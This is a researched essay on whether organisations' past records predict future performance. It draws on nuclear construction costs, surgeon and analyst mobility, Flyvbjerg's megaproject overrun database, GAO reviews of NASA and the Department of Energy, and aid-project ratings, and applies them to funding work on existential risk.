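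The strikes were a mild test of whether an organisation keeps its skill through an interruption, because supervisors took the strikers' places on the line and so the people who knew how to run production stayed in practice. An agency that keeps its experienced staff busy between emergencies might preserve its skill in the same way. The strikes give no reason to expect this of an agency that disbands its team after each emergency and hires a new one for the next.

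### French reactors

In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) estimates that the real construction cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Yet the French nuclear programme had almost everything that ought to help an organisation learn. Électricité de France, the state utility, managed construction itself with thousands of its own engineers. It began with a proven American design, ordered reactors in standard series, and faced stable regulation and hardly any effective opposition. It had completed 58 reactors by 2000, which Grubler considers the most successful expansion of a complex, large-scale technology in the recent history of industrialised countries.

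| Series | Reactors | Years of construction | Average time to build (months) | Cost per kilowatt (thousands of 1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (900 MW) | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 (900 MW) | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 (900 MW) | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 (1,300 MW) | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 (1,300 MW) | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 (1,500 MW) | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

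An earlier paper by Grubler, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), called this "negative learning by doing". The builders did not necessarily get worse with practice, because they were not repeating the same job. Grubler mainly blames changes in design. The utility wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership, which led to a new design for the last four reactors. Orders also slowed after 1981, and construction took longer. Grubler thinks safety improvements explain little of the increase.

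Design changes cannot fully explain the increase, because the first three series used essentially the same reactor and the cost still rose by a third between CP0 and CP2. But these figures are estimates, because official records gave spending by year, not by reactor, and Grubler had to use a model to infer the cost of each one. Escobar Rangel and Leveque, who used construction costs from the French Court of Auditors, found a smaller increase overall and evidence of learning among reactors of the same model. In their analysis, standardisation saved money, but the move to larger reactors raised costs.

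The utility's operating costs stayed flat from 1984, even though it increasingly had to vary its reactors' output to match demand. Anyone who judged it by the cost of its last few reactors would have badly underrated it as an operator.

Researchers disagree about whether France was typical. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that earlier studies concentrated on France and the United States and covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. Using data from seven countries, they found milder cost increases in many places and falling costs in some countries and periods. Two of them worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls it an extraordinary claim that people get worse at something the more they do it.

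In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused the original researchers of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs (what a reactor would cost if it took no time to build) because these exclude interest, which makes slow builders look better than they should. At 8% interest, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a reactor that takes five years to build and about 51% to one that takes ten.

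In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that their critics had confused learning curves with experience curves. A learning curve usually describes how a producer improves as it repeats a task, while an experience curve describes how total costs change as an industry's output grows. They also said the critics had confused the trend in costs with cost overruns, the amounts by which projects exceed their own budgets.

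An organisation's costs can rise while it gets better at its work, if each job is harder than the last, so rising costs alone don't show that it has failed to learn. A government that wants to benefit from a builder's experience should probably order the same design again, without trying to improve it.

### Hiring people and reassigning tasks

Most existential risks give organisations no chance to repeat the same task, so any useful experience has to carry over from other work or other places. Heart surgery is a good test of whether experience carries over, because many surgeons operate at several hospitals over the same period. A surgeon's patients at one hospital are less likely to die when the surgeon has recently done more operations there, but extra operations at other hospitals bring no significant improvement. Part of what looks like a surgeon's personal skill is probably familiarity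 with particular colleagues, equipment and routines.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* uses data on 71 heart surgeons, who performed more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new type of operation was introduced. Practice at a given procedure improved a surgeon's results more than practice at related ones did, but less of its benefit carried over to other hospitals.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that star financial analysts, who assess companies for investors, also did worse as soon as they changed employers, and that the decline lasted at least five years. The study covered 1988 to 1996, according to an earlier version of the paper (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004). The decline was steepest for analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. Those who joined an equally strong firm did worse for only two years, and those who joined a better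 firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

Regression to the mean would produce some decline in any group of stars, but it does not easily explain why those who brought their colleagues did not decline. Selection might explain it, because a firm may agree to hire a whole team only when the team is exceptionally good, and a star whose work is already slipping may have to settle for a weaker firm. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, found that female stars often kept up their performance after a move. Groysberg attributes this to their relying less on networks inside the firm and choosing their new employers more carefully.

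A donor who funds a new laboratory because of its director's record should therefore expect less than that record suggests, perhaps for several years. The donor can make success more likely by paying for the director's close colleagues to move as well, and by making sure the new laboratory is at least as well equipped as the old one. But surgeons and analysts are individual performers, and it is uncertain how well these findings apply to someone who mainly runs an institution. Aid project managers are a closer match for that role.

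An existing organisation that takes on a new task keeps its colleagues and routines together but lacks practice at the task itself. Its earlier practice sometimes carries over. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, which flew both the Delta IV and the Atlas V. American regulators allowed this monopoly partly because they expected a shared workforce to make both rockets more reliable. Su and colleagues found some evidence that it did, since additional launches of one rocket were associated with greater reliability in the other.

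Those two rockets did almost the same job. A space agency could reasonably hope for similar benefits if it moved its engineers from scientific probes to asteroid deflection. But its launches would do little to prepare it to persuade other governments to accept the risk that a failed deflection might move the impact point into their territory.

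## Cost and schedule records of very large projects

Researchers can count failures in rocket launches and liver transplants because both happen often. Much of the work that could reduce existential risk would happen only once and at great expense, so the closest evidence may be the results of other large projects. Researchers mostly judge these projects by cost and time, because budgets and dates are easier to find than evidence of what a project achieved.

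Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has the best-known collection of these records, covering more than 16,000 projects. His co-author, the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the main results in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). A little under half of projects stay within budget, about 8.5% also finish on time, and about 0.5% also deliver the benefits their planners promised.

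This is a strict standard, since a project that finishes slightly late or 1% over budget counts as a failure. The 0.5% figure is also probably based on far fewer than 16,000 projects. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) had data on both costs and benefits for only 327 of its 2,062 public investments.

### What goes into the database

Flyvbjerg's team takes its figures from project owners' accounts and from public sources such as auditors' reports and academic research. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, accept only reliable written records. They measure overrun by dividing the actual cost by the estimated cost, after removing inflation. The estimate is the one from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. If an owner approves a project at $1 billion and it costs $1.5 billion, the overrun is 50%.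 The team could compare costs in this way for 11,011 projects of 23 types, including these:

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
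| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects make up almost half of the sample, and some are tiny. The largest overrun in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) was on a software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. An average over all project types is therefore a poor guide to very large projects. The figures for individual types are more useful, though several are based on a few dozen projects or fewer.

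Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because the database is not public. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) says that owners often insist on confidentiality before they share data. It also says that the sample is probably unrepresentative, because it consists of projects that had good records. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues expect true overruns to be larger, because organisations that keep good records tend to be well managed and managers may hide their worst results. This is plausible, but data from auditors' reports could overstate overruns if auditors tend to examine projects in trouble.

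The record of England's highways agency looks much better. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman 2024) examined all 138 major road schemes that the agency completed between 2001 and 2016, and listed them so that others could repeat the analysis. The median overrun was 2.4%, and in the second half of the period the typical scheme cost 6% less than budgeted. Part of the contrast with Flyvbjerg's 15% for roads comes from the choice of average. In a study of 620 Norwegian road projects that Chapman cites, the mean overrun was 7.9% and the median 2.0%. But the choice of average cannot explain why the English schemes as a group cost slightly less than budgeted. Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company and Chapman is a vice president of the Association for Project Management, so both have interests in the matter.

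### Fat tails

Most overruns are modest, but a few are so large that they dominate the averages. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, reports that 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, and that their average overrun was 447%. These alone add about 80 percentage points to the mean overrun for IT, which is only 73%. If both figures describe the same projects, the other 82% must have come in roughly 10% under budget on average.

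Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou fitted a Pareto distribution to the large overruns. In this distribution, the share of projects that cost more than x times their estimate is proportional to

x^(−α)

They put α at 2.63 for solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines together, so doubling x cuts the share to about a sixth. They put it at 0.97 for all other types, so doubling x cuts the share only to about half. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average never settles because eventually one project outweighs all the earlier ones. I would not read the fitted curve literally, since no real project can cost an infinite amount and 0.97 is very close to the threshold.

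 Even so, a handful of disasters can plainly decide what a whole programme costs.

Fat tails also make the correction for regression to the mean less reliable, because costs may have no stable average to regress to. An organisation whose ten projects all came in near budget may just not have had a huge overrun yet. If one project in twenty ends in a huge overrun, about 60% of organisations will complete ten projects without one.

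### What an overrun measures

An overrun compares a result with a forecast, so an organisation can avoid one either by building cheaply or by asking for more money at the start. The size of the overrun also depends on which forecast one picks. Construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted Flyvbjerg's team to use the budget at contract signing, which would usually make overruns smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that this budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, while the earlier estimate shows whether decision makers knew what they were agreeing to. A donor choosing whom to fund also needs to know what it is agreeing to, so the earlier baseline is more useful to it.

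The two sides also disagree about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, blames optimism and deliberately low estimates by people competing for funds. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data is not the cause, because estimates are too low more often than too high and have not improved over 70 years. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* describes the rival view that overruns come from changes to a project between its first plans and its completion.

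Choosing the cheapest proposal can lead to overruns even when estimates are unbiased and plans don't change. Suppose a donor receives ten honest proposals for the same job, with estimates that are too high as often as too low, and funds the cheapest. Its estimate is probably too low, so the project will probably run over. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this kind of selection may affect their data. Similarly, a donor who funds whichever organisation promises the largest reduction in risk will usually get less than promised.

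### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is to forecast a project from the results of similar projects instead of from its own plan. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result.

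In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Suppose designers expect a spacecraft for deflecting an asteroid to cost $1 billion. The reference class could be the 97 aerospace projects in the table. If nothing suggests that the new project is better or worse than those, their mean overrun of 60% gives an expected cost of $1.6 billion. Planners call the amount they add to the original estimate an uplift. An uplift of 50% would give a budget of $1.5 billion, but 42% of the aerospace projects ran over by more than 50%. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of having enough money would need a larger uplift.

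There is little direct evidence that the method improves forecasts of large projects. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg cites, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Students who first had to give their own and their peers' entrance scores made predictions that were 20% lower but still overconfident. Outside information evidently makes people more realistic, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes budgets accurate.

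Britain adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and English road schemes later tended to finish under budget, as one would expect if officials had added generous uplifts. But Chapman credits several changes, including better estimates, procurement and programme management. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that the costs of HS2, a British high-speed railway, doubled even though Flyvbjerg's team helped to assess its risks.

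New technologies have no obvious reference class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so cost estimators use data on overruns from other large projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls this the only practical option for now, but acknowledges doubts about whether risk patterns carry over between fields.

### Repeated and one-off work

Builders assemble a solar farm from many copies of the same part, but design a nuclear waste store for one place. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou think this explains much of the difference in overruns, because repetition makes problems easier to contain and gives builders practice. The projects they classed as modular (solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines) had a mean overrun of 12%, against 54% for everything else.

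The test is weaker than it looks because Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no accepted measure of modularity and gave the label "modular" to the four project types with the lowest mean overruns. This guaranteed that the modular group would have the lower mean. Pipelines make up 71% of that group and IT projects just over half of the other, so the test largely compares pipelines with IT projects. Roads counted as non-modular but did almost as well as pipelines. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the test with better data.

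*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compared 203 space missions by NASA and SpaceX. It found that SpaceX, which builds on a repeatable design, was ten times cheaper and twice as fast, with almost no overruns. Some of that gap may come from differences in the work, because launching satellites allows more repetition than exploring other planets.

If repetition does help, organisations managing existential risk would be at a disadvantage, because they would do much of the work for the first time. Planners could still make some of it repetitive. A space agency could build several identical interceptors and practise on harmless asteroids, and a health agency could stockpile standard protective masks. A government would probably find it harder to practise negotiating a treaty on a new technology.

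A fixed deadline may make one-off work even more expensive. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024) found that all 23 Olympic Games with usable figures had gone over budget, by 159% on average. They suggest this may be because organisers cannot move the opening date or cut the programme, so only the cost can change. An agency preparing to deflect an approaching asteroid would be in a similar position, and few people would object to the extra spending if the spacecraft launched in time.

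### NASA and the Department of Energy

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes its reviews of NASA's major projects and has kept NASA's management of them on its high-risk list for more than 30 years. Yet GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that most of the 18 major projects in development had no new delay or overrun in the past year. The 18 projects had a cumulative overrun of nearly $4.7 billion, almost three quarters of which came from the Orion crew capsule. GAO's *NASA* (2025), which covers a longer period, found that most projects that had completed development since 2009 avoided significant overruns, and that three of the 53 projects it analysed accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

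NASA's totals can change for reasons unrelated to its performance. Orion carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, which ended its development, so its overrun of about $3.5 billion will drop out of next year's figures. NASA also sets a new baseline when a project's development cost grows by 30% or more. Its experimental supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, a year after its revised date but more than three and a half years after its original date.

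NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding dangerous asteroids, is the project most relevant to asteroid defence, and it had no new overrun or delay. But NASA lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects from the cuts. If skill depends on teams as much as the studies of surgeons and financial analysts suggest, NASA's past results may now be a worse guide to its future ones.

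The Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons plants and cleans up their waste, has a worse record. GAO has classed its contract management as high-risk since 1990. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the weapons stockpile. Between 2023 and 2025, the cumulative overrun on the agency's major construction projects grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and the delay from 9 to 30 years. Two buildings at a uranium plant accounted for about 80% of the overrun, but seven of the other 14 projects were also more than 20% over budget or expected to be. Officials and project documents often blamed poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices.

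Cleanup costs have risen far more. According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), the cost of continuing work, such as treating soil, had increased by more than $75 billion since GAO's 2022 assessment, and the department could not fully analyse why. In a separate review of cleanup contracts, GAO found that costs generally grew least under contracts that put more of the risk on the contractor. A government could use such contracts, but they may not be what limited the growth, since officials may prefer them when the work is easy to predict.

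### Overruns and results

Two very large projects went over budget by similar percentages but had very different results. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business, and GAO's *NASA* (2019) listed it among the costly programmes that had missed their cost and schedule goals. It launched in December 2021 and has worked very well. Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that the budget of a British programme to digitise the health service in England grew from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion, an increase of 439%. The government decided in 2011 to dismantle the programme, and even generous estimates put its benefits at a quarter of its cost.

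A record with no reported cost overruns can also be misleading. NASA had not reported any overrun on Mobile Launcher 2, a launch tower for its Moon rocket, when it halted construction in February 2026.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that it can be good for planners to underestimate the difficulties ahead, because they would never start if they knew the truth, but once in trouble they find creative ways to overcome it. He called this the "hiding hand". Flyvbjerg and Bester tested the idea and found that in 80% of projects, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark was an exception, with costs 45% above forecast and benefits 90% above forecast. Overall, such successes did not make up for the other projects.

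A project can fall short of its forecast and still be worth building. If planners expect benefits of three times the cost, a 50% overrun and a 20% shortfall in benefits still leave benefits of 1.6 times the cost. Välilä (2024) used simulations in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* to show that a project can have large forecast errors and still do more good than harm. Välilä also objects that the database measures benefits by first-year demand, which is a poor guide to a project's lifetime value. Chapman used official estimates of lifetime benefits and found that 93% of the English road schemes were worth at least what they cost.

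Engineering success does not guarantee value either. The Channel Tunnel provides a fast and convenient service, but an evaluation cited in Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) found that the British economy would have been better off without it.

These records are more useful for deciding how much money to set aside and when to start than for judging how far a project reduced the chance of a catastrophe, which none of them measures. Cost overruns can increase risk by taking money from other protection, or by leading politicians to cancel a project, as Congress did with the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator. Delay could matter even more. In preliminary results that Flyvbjerg reports, dams took 45% longer than planned on average. With the same delay, a deflection mission planned to take ten years would take 14.5, too late for an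 asteroid due in 14 years, even if it kept to its budget.

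## Success ratings of aid projects

Aid agencies grade each finished project against its stated objective to try to record whether it achieved its purpose, which cost and schedule records do not show. They have graded thousands of projects, from rural clinics to tax reforms, and researchers can often find out who ran each one. Aid is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can check whether managers with good track records do better on other projects.

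### How the banks grade projects

The World Bank, which lends to the governments of poorer countries, sets a "development objective" for each project. When the project ends, its manager reports on how far it met that objective. The bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews the report and rates the project's outcome on a six-point scale from "highly unsatisfactory" to "highly satisfactory". For about a quarter of projects, evaluators also visit the country and write a longer assessment. Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015), in *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, describe a similar system with a four-point scale at the Asian Development Bank.

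A project's rating depends partly on who grades it. A third of the Asian Development Bank projects that Bulman and colleagues studied had been graded only by their managers. Projects were about 20 percentage points less likely to be rated successful, other things being equal, when the bank's independent evaluators had checked the manager's report. Political pressure on the World Bank's ratings seems limited. Kilby and Michaelowa tested several geopolitical influences and found that only a country's temporary membership of the UN Security Council affected ratings.

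The success rates of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) are hard to compare. In Asia, 78.3% of the World Bank's projects were rated successful, against 64.9% of the ADB's. But the ADB also counts sustainability towards its overall rating, and it had a smaller share of its projects in China, where about 90% of each bank's projects were rated successful. With the World Bank's mix of countries, the ADB's success rate would have been 71.0%.

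### Grades and real effects

A good grade does not show that a project made a difference. To measure a project's effect, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose 60% of children in a district are vaccinated, and the share would rise to 74% without outside help. A project that aims for 70% and reaches 75% gets a good grade, although it added only one percentage point. A project that aims for 90% and reaches 85% gets a worse grade, although it added eleven. Managers who want good grades therefore have a reason to set easy objectives.

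In *Minding the Gap* (2023), Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon compared project ratings from eight donors with national statistics such as school enrolment, infant mortality and access to energy. More aid was associated with slightly better results. For example, doubling energy aid per person was associated with a 2-point increase in the share of people with access to energy. If ratings measured real effects, highly rated aid should have been associated with better results than the same amount of poorly rated aid. This was true only in fiscal management, where the outcome was tax revenue. Ratings added no information in health, education and energy, and higher ratings were associated with slightly worse results in water and sanitation.

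National statistics can miss a project's impact, because a project can transform one province and barely change the national average. But Goldemberg and colleagues detected the effect of the amount of aid in the same statistics. If the ratings were a good guide to impact, it is hard to explain why they added so little.

They then trained machine-learning models on World Bank project documents to predict whether a country's results in a sector, five years after a project ended, would be better than its circumstances suggested. Given one project followed by better results than expected and one followed by worse, the best models ranked the pair correctly nearly 70% of the time. The most useful predictor was how far a project's wording departed from the average for its sector, which Goldemberg and colleagues interpret as a sign that staff had adapted the project to the country. They warn that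 adding local names to a document would not improve results. Ratings were unimportant in these models too, though Goldemberg and colleagues suggest in the journal version of their paper that the text of the final reviews may predict outcomes even if the ratings do not.

A record of good ratings is therefore evidence that an organisation meets its own objectives, but much weaker evidence that its work has wider effects. This difference could be even greater for existential risk, because a programme that aims to train 500 inspectors can earn the top rating without making a catastrophe less likely, and no national statistic would show whether it had reduced the risk.

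### Countries and managers

Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013), in *Good countries or good projects?*, examined more than 6,000 World Bank projects evaluated between 1983 and 2011. Projects did better in countries with better policies and institutions, but differences between countries accounted for only about 20% of the variation in ratings. The other 80% was between projects in the same country. Bulman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 3,821 World Bank projects and 1,342 Asian Development Bank projects, with differences between countries accounting for 10% to 25% of the variation.

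Good management cannot explain all of the other 80%, which also includes luck, differences between graders and the difficulty of each objective. Goldemberg and colleagues know of no study that explains more than 30% of the variation in ratings. Some of the missing causes may be political. Kilby (2025) studies whether choosing sites for political reasons harms results, using each project's distance from the birthplace of the country's leader. Other causes may be absent from the data. *A Puzzle with Missing Pieces* (Ashton, Friedman and colleagues, 2022) found that the World Bank's routine records omit important inputs that correlate with later performance.

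Bulman and colleagues measured a manager's record as the success rate of the manager's other projects, giving more weight to those the manager ran for longer. If a manager ran project A, a success, for its whole life and project B, a failure, for half of its life, the manager's record for project C is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the manager's record, or 28 percentage points, went with a 6.0-point higher chance of success. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of the country's policies went with a 3.6-point higher chance. Managers' records seem to matter at both banks, since the difference between the banks was not statistically significant. In *Uncovering Factors of Project Success*, Langley reviewed 32 studies of World Bank projects and found that the manager's record was among the factors researchers most often linked to success.

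The difference between 6.0 points for managers and 3.6 for policy is less decisive than it looks, because both figures come from a model that also includes manager turnover and early warnings of trouble. Before Bulman and colleagues added the warnings, turnover and managers' records, an equal improvement in policy went with about 6.3 points in the same group of projects. Bad policy may cause some of the early warnings, so controlling for them could hide part of its effect. Bad management could cause some too, so the 6.0 points may also be too low. Denizer and colleagues had found that managers and policy mattered about equally.

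Bulman and colleagues' measure of a manager's record also included projects that finished after the one being assessed, so it is not a forecast. For an Asian Development Bank project that ended in 2005, the record could include results from as late as 2010, which nobody could have known when choosing the manager. The 6 points show that some managers' projects tend to do well together, but not that past success predicts future success.

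Even taken at face value, the result implies that only about a fifth of a manager's apparent advantage (6 of 28 points) carries over to another project. Much of the rest is probably luck, since most managers have short records. *Bureaucrat Allocation in the Public Sector* (Limodio, 2020) covers 715 managers who ran 3,385 projects, an average of fewer than five each.

Limodio also found that the World Bank tended to send its better managers to countries where projects did worse, and sent even better ones there after natural disasters. Some of this pattern could be a statistical artefact, because an error that makes a manager look too good also makes the country look too bad. If it is real, a simple success rate will underrate the managers who take the hardest jobs. An organisation judging who could run a catastrophe response should therefore compare managers' results with what others achieved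 in similar places.

Some managers may also just be good at getting high ratings. They help set the objectives and they write the first assessment, so a manager who chooses modest goals and writes persuasive reports could build an excellent record without doing more good than other managers.

*Dance Partners Matter* (Dolan and O'Brien-Udry, 2025) comes closer to a real forecast, although it studies officials of the borrowing governments, who do most of the work of carrying out World Bank projects. It compares the rating of each official's first project in the data with the average rating of that official's later ones. Each extra point on the first project was associated with an extra 0.45 of a point on the later ones, but there were only 64 cases. Among officials from the same country, the figure fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of what looks like an official's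 skill may therefore be due to the country, or the sample may be too small to separate the two.

### Early warnings

In *Predicting World Bank project outcome ratings* (2014), Geli, Kraay and Nobakht built statistical models from features visible early in a project's life, and tested some of the models on projects they had not used to build them. These models predicted the final ratings better than the assessments of the staff running the projects.

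World Bank managers regularly report whether they expect a project to meet its objective, and they were much too optimistic. Bulman and colleagues found that managers gave only 13.2% of projects a negative rating during the first half of the project, but evaluators rated 26.0% unsatisfactory at the end. Only 14% of the projects with an early negative rating went on to succeed. These figures imply that early negative ratings identified about 44% of the eventual failures.

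At the Asian Development Bank, 9.1% of projects received an early warning and 31.1% failed. Of the projects with warnings, 65% recovered, so the warnings identified only about a tenth of the failures, although the bank's data on warnings began in 2000 and miss some earlier ones. The bank may have been better at rescuing projects in trouble, but Bulman and colleagues suggest that its managers may have reported only the problems they expected to solve. A high recovery rate is evidence of good management only if staff report serious problems as readily as small ones.

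The reports would be more useful if the organisation learned from them. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that the bank had learned little from failure or from operations it cancelled or dropped. Project teams relied much more on what people remembered from other projects than on the formal lessons in completion reports.

Aid projects can easily lose knowledge when people leave. World Bank managers stayed with a project for an average of 2.9 years, and Asian Development Bank managers for 1.6. Frequent changes of manager were associated with worse ratings at the World Bank but not at the Asian Development Bank. Failing projects may drive managers away, so turnover did not necessarily cause the worse ratings. The World Bank deliberately moves staff between posts, partly to prevent corruption. Heinzel and Tobin, in *Managing Turnover*, argue that such moves do less harm when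 they are planned and the successor has relevant experience. They report that unexpected departures were associated with worse purchasing practices and more formal complaints.

A donor who relies on a manager's record should therefore ask how long the manager will stay. Work to reduce existential risk may take decades, and the manager could leave after three years.

### Autonomy and control

Organisations differ in how much freedom they give their field staff. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2019) analysed more than 9,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 140 countries. An earlier draft, *Navigation by Judgment* (2014), used over 14,000 evaluations. Honig argues that politicians who distrust an agency demand measurable results, so its managers set targets for field staff, who then lose the freedom to respond to what they see.

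Honig measured autonomy from surveys that donors and recipient countries completed between 2005 and 2010. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines freedom from political pressure with willingness to give up control. Agencies scored higher for, among other things, having predictable funding and using recipient countries' own systems for managing money and buying goods. This kind of autonomy differs from the policy autonomy of international bodies, which is their freedom from capture by particular states. Honig also asked aid experts to judge the agencies' autonomy, and their answers correlated at 0.73 with the survey scores.

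To measure how unpredictable a country was, Honig used an index of state fragility, which covers security, government and economic and social conditions. The basic model was:

rating = β₁ × unpredictability + β₂ × unpredictability × autonomy + agency average + controls + error

Honig found a negative β₁, meaning that projects do worse in unpredictable countries, and a positive β₂, meaning that autonomy reduces the damage. The predicted rating of the least autonomous agency was more than half a point lower on the six-point scale in a country as fragile as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia. For the most autonomous agency, the difference was only about 0.06 of a point.

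The model removes each agency's average rating, so it cannot show which agency did best, but the result is protected from agencies that grade all their projects generously. This would not help if autonomous agencies were especially generous in fragile countries, but the result held when Honig controlled for whether staff or independent evaluators graded the projects. A more serious weakness is that there are only nine agencies, so anything else the autonomous ones have in common could explain the pattern. Honig also gave each agency a single autonomy score for projects that span almost twenty years.

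Two similar programmes in South Africa show how control can affect aid work. USAID, the US aid agency, and DFID, then its British counterpart, both tried to improve how municipalities ran their finances and services. USAID mostly sent trainers to run sessions and counted attendance. DFID placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals. According to Honig's interviews, DFID's programme did better, though it was no great success.

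South Africa was a relatively predictable country, so unpredictability does not fully explain that difference. The problem seems to have been that attendance was easy to count but had little to do with competent local government. Honig expects tight control to work better where targets closely match the real goal, or where everyone should follow the same procedure. Tight control also limits the damage from corrupt staff and honest mistakes.

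Monitoring may also help projects. In a study of 1,300 World Bank projects, Raimondo found that those with better monitoring and evaluation got better ratings, even after controlling for who managed them. This may be because managers used the information to correct mistakes, or because good records make it easier to persuade an evaluator that a project succeeded. Reinsberg (2025) avoids relying on evaluators by using household wealth, child mortality and the quality of government in 1,753 regions. The results for aid that donors delegated to international organisations were mixed, and varied with the outcome and the type of funding.

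Honig's findings suggest that funders of work on existential risk should be careful with numerical targets. An agency trying to restrain a dangerous technology might report how many meetings it held or countries it visited, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. Staff would then have a reason to hold more meetings, whether or not the meetings reduced the risk.

But the case for giving staff more freedom is weaker in managing existential risk than in aid. DFID's advisers could see whether a municipality's accounts were improving, and change their approach if they weren't. Somebody trying to prevent a war or an engineered pandemic may never find out whether a decision was right. Honig also studied average results, and an aid agency can accept some bad projects in return for better ones elsewhere. A laboratory that handles a deadly virus cannot, because one mistake could outweigh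 all the benefits, and strict rules about protective equipment closely match its real goal. Diplomats and emergency teams have more to gain from freedom to act on local knowledge.

### Transparency and appeals

Outside scrutiny is another form of control, and it seems to help when officials cannot easily avoid it. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (Honig, Lall and Parks, 2020) examines about 20,000 projects by 12 donors. The donors adopted, at different times and in different forms, rules giving the public a right to request information. The paper compares how project ratings changed after a donor adopted such rules with changes at donors that had not.

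Rules on access to information were associated with better project ratings only when they let people appeal refusals to an independent body. In one case, an activist from the Turkish city of Bartın asked the World Bank for information about a disaster-recovery project. The bank refused, and the activist lost two appeals because the information did not exist. Even so, the case took up so much time that staff in the Ankara office began to follow the bank's rules more carefully.

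The comparison accounts for lasting differences between donors, but a donor that introduced appeals may have made other reforms at the same time. Ratings might also rise because staff keep better records. Still, a new organisation could copy a right of appeal cheaply. The appeals process would need changes for work on weapons or dangerous pathogens, where publishing information can create a risk. An independent panel with security clearance could hear appeals in private, though the donor studies did not test this.

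These findings are compatible with Honig's earlier work on control. A right to information leaves field staff free to choose what to do, although they may later have to show what they did, whereas a target sets in advance what they must produce.

### Whether the findings hold for other donors

Most research on aid ratings studies World Bank projects, because the Bank publishes the most data. In *Results from single-donor analyses of project aid success*, Briggs (2020) repeated some of the main tests on seven donors. For most of them, project ratings varied in similar ways with conditions in the recipient country and features of the project.

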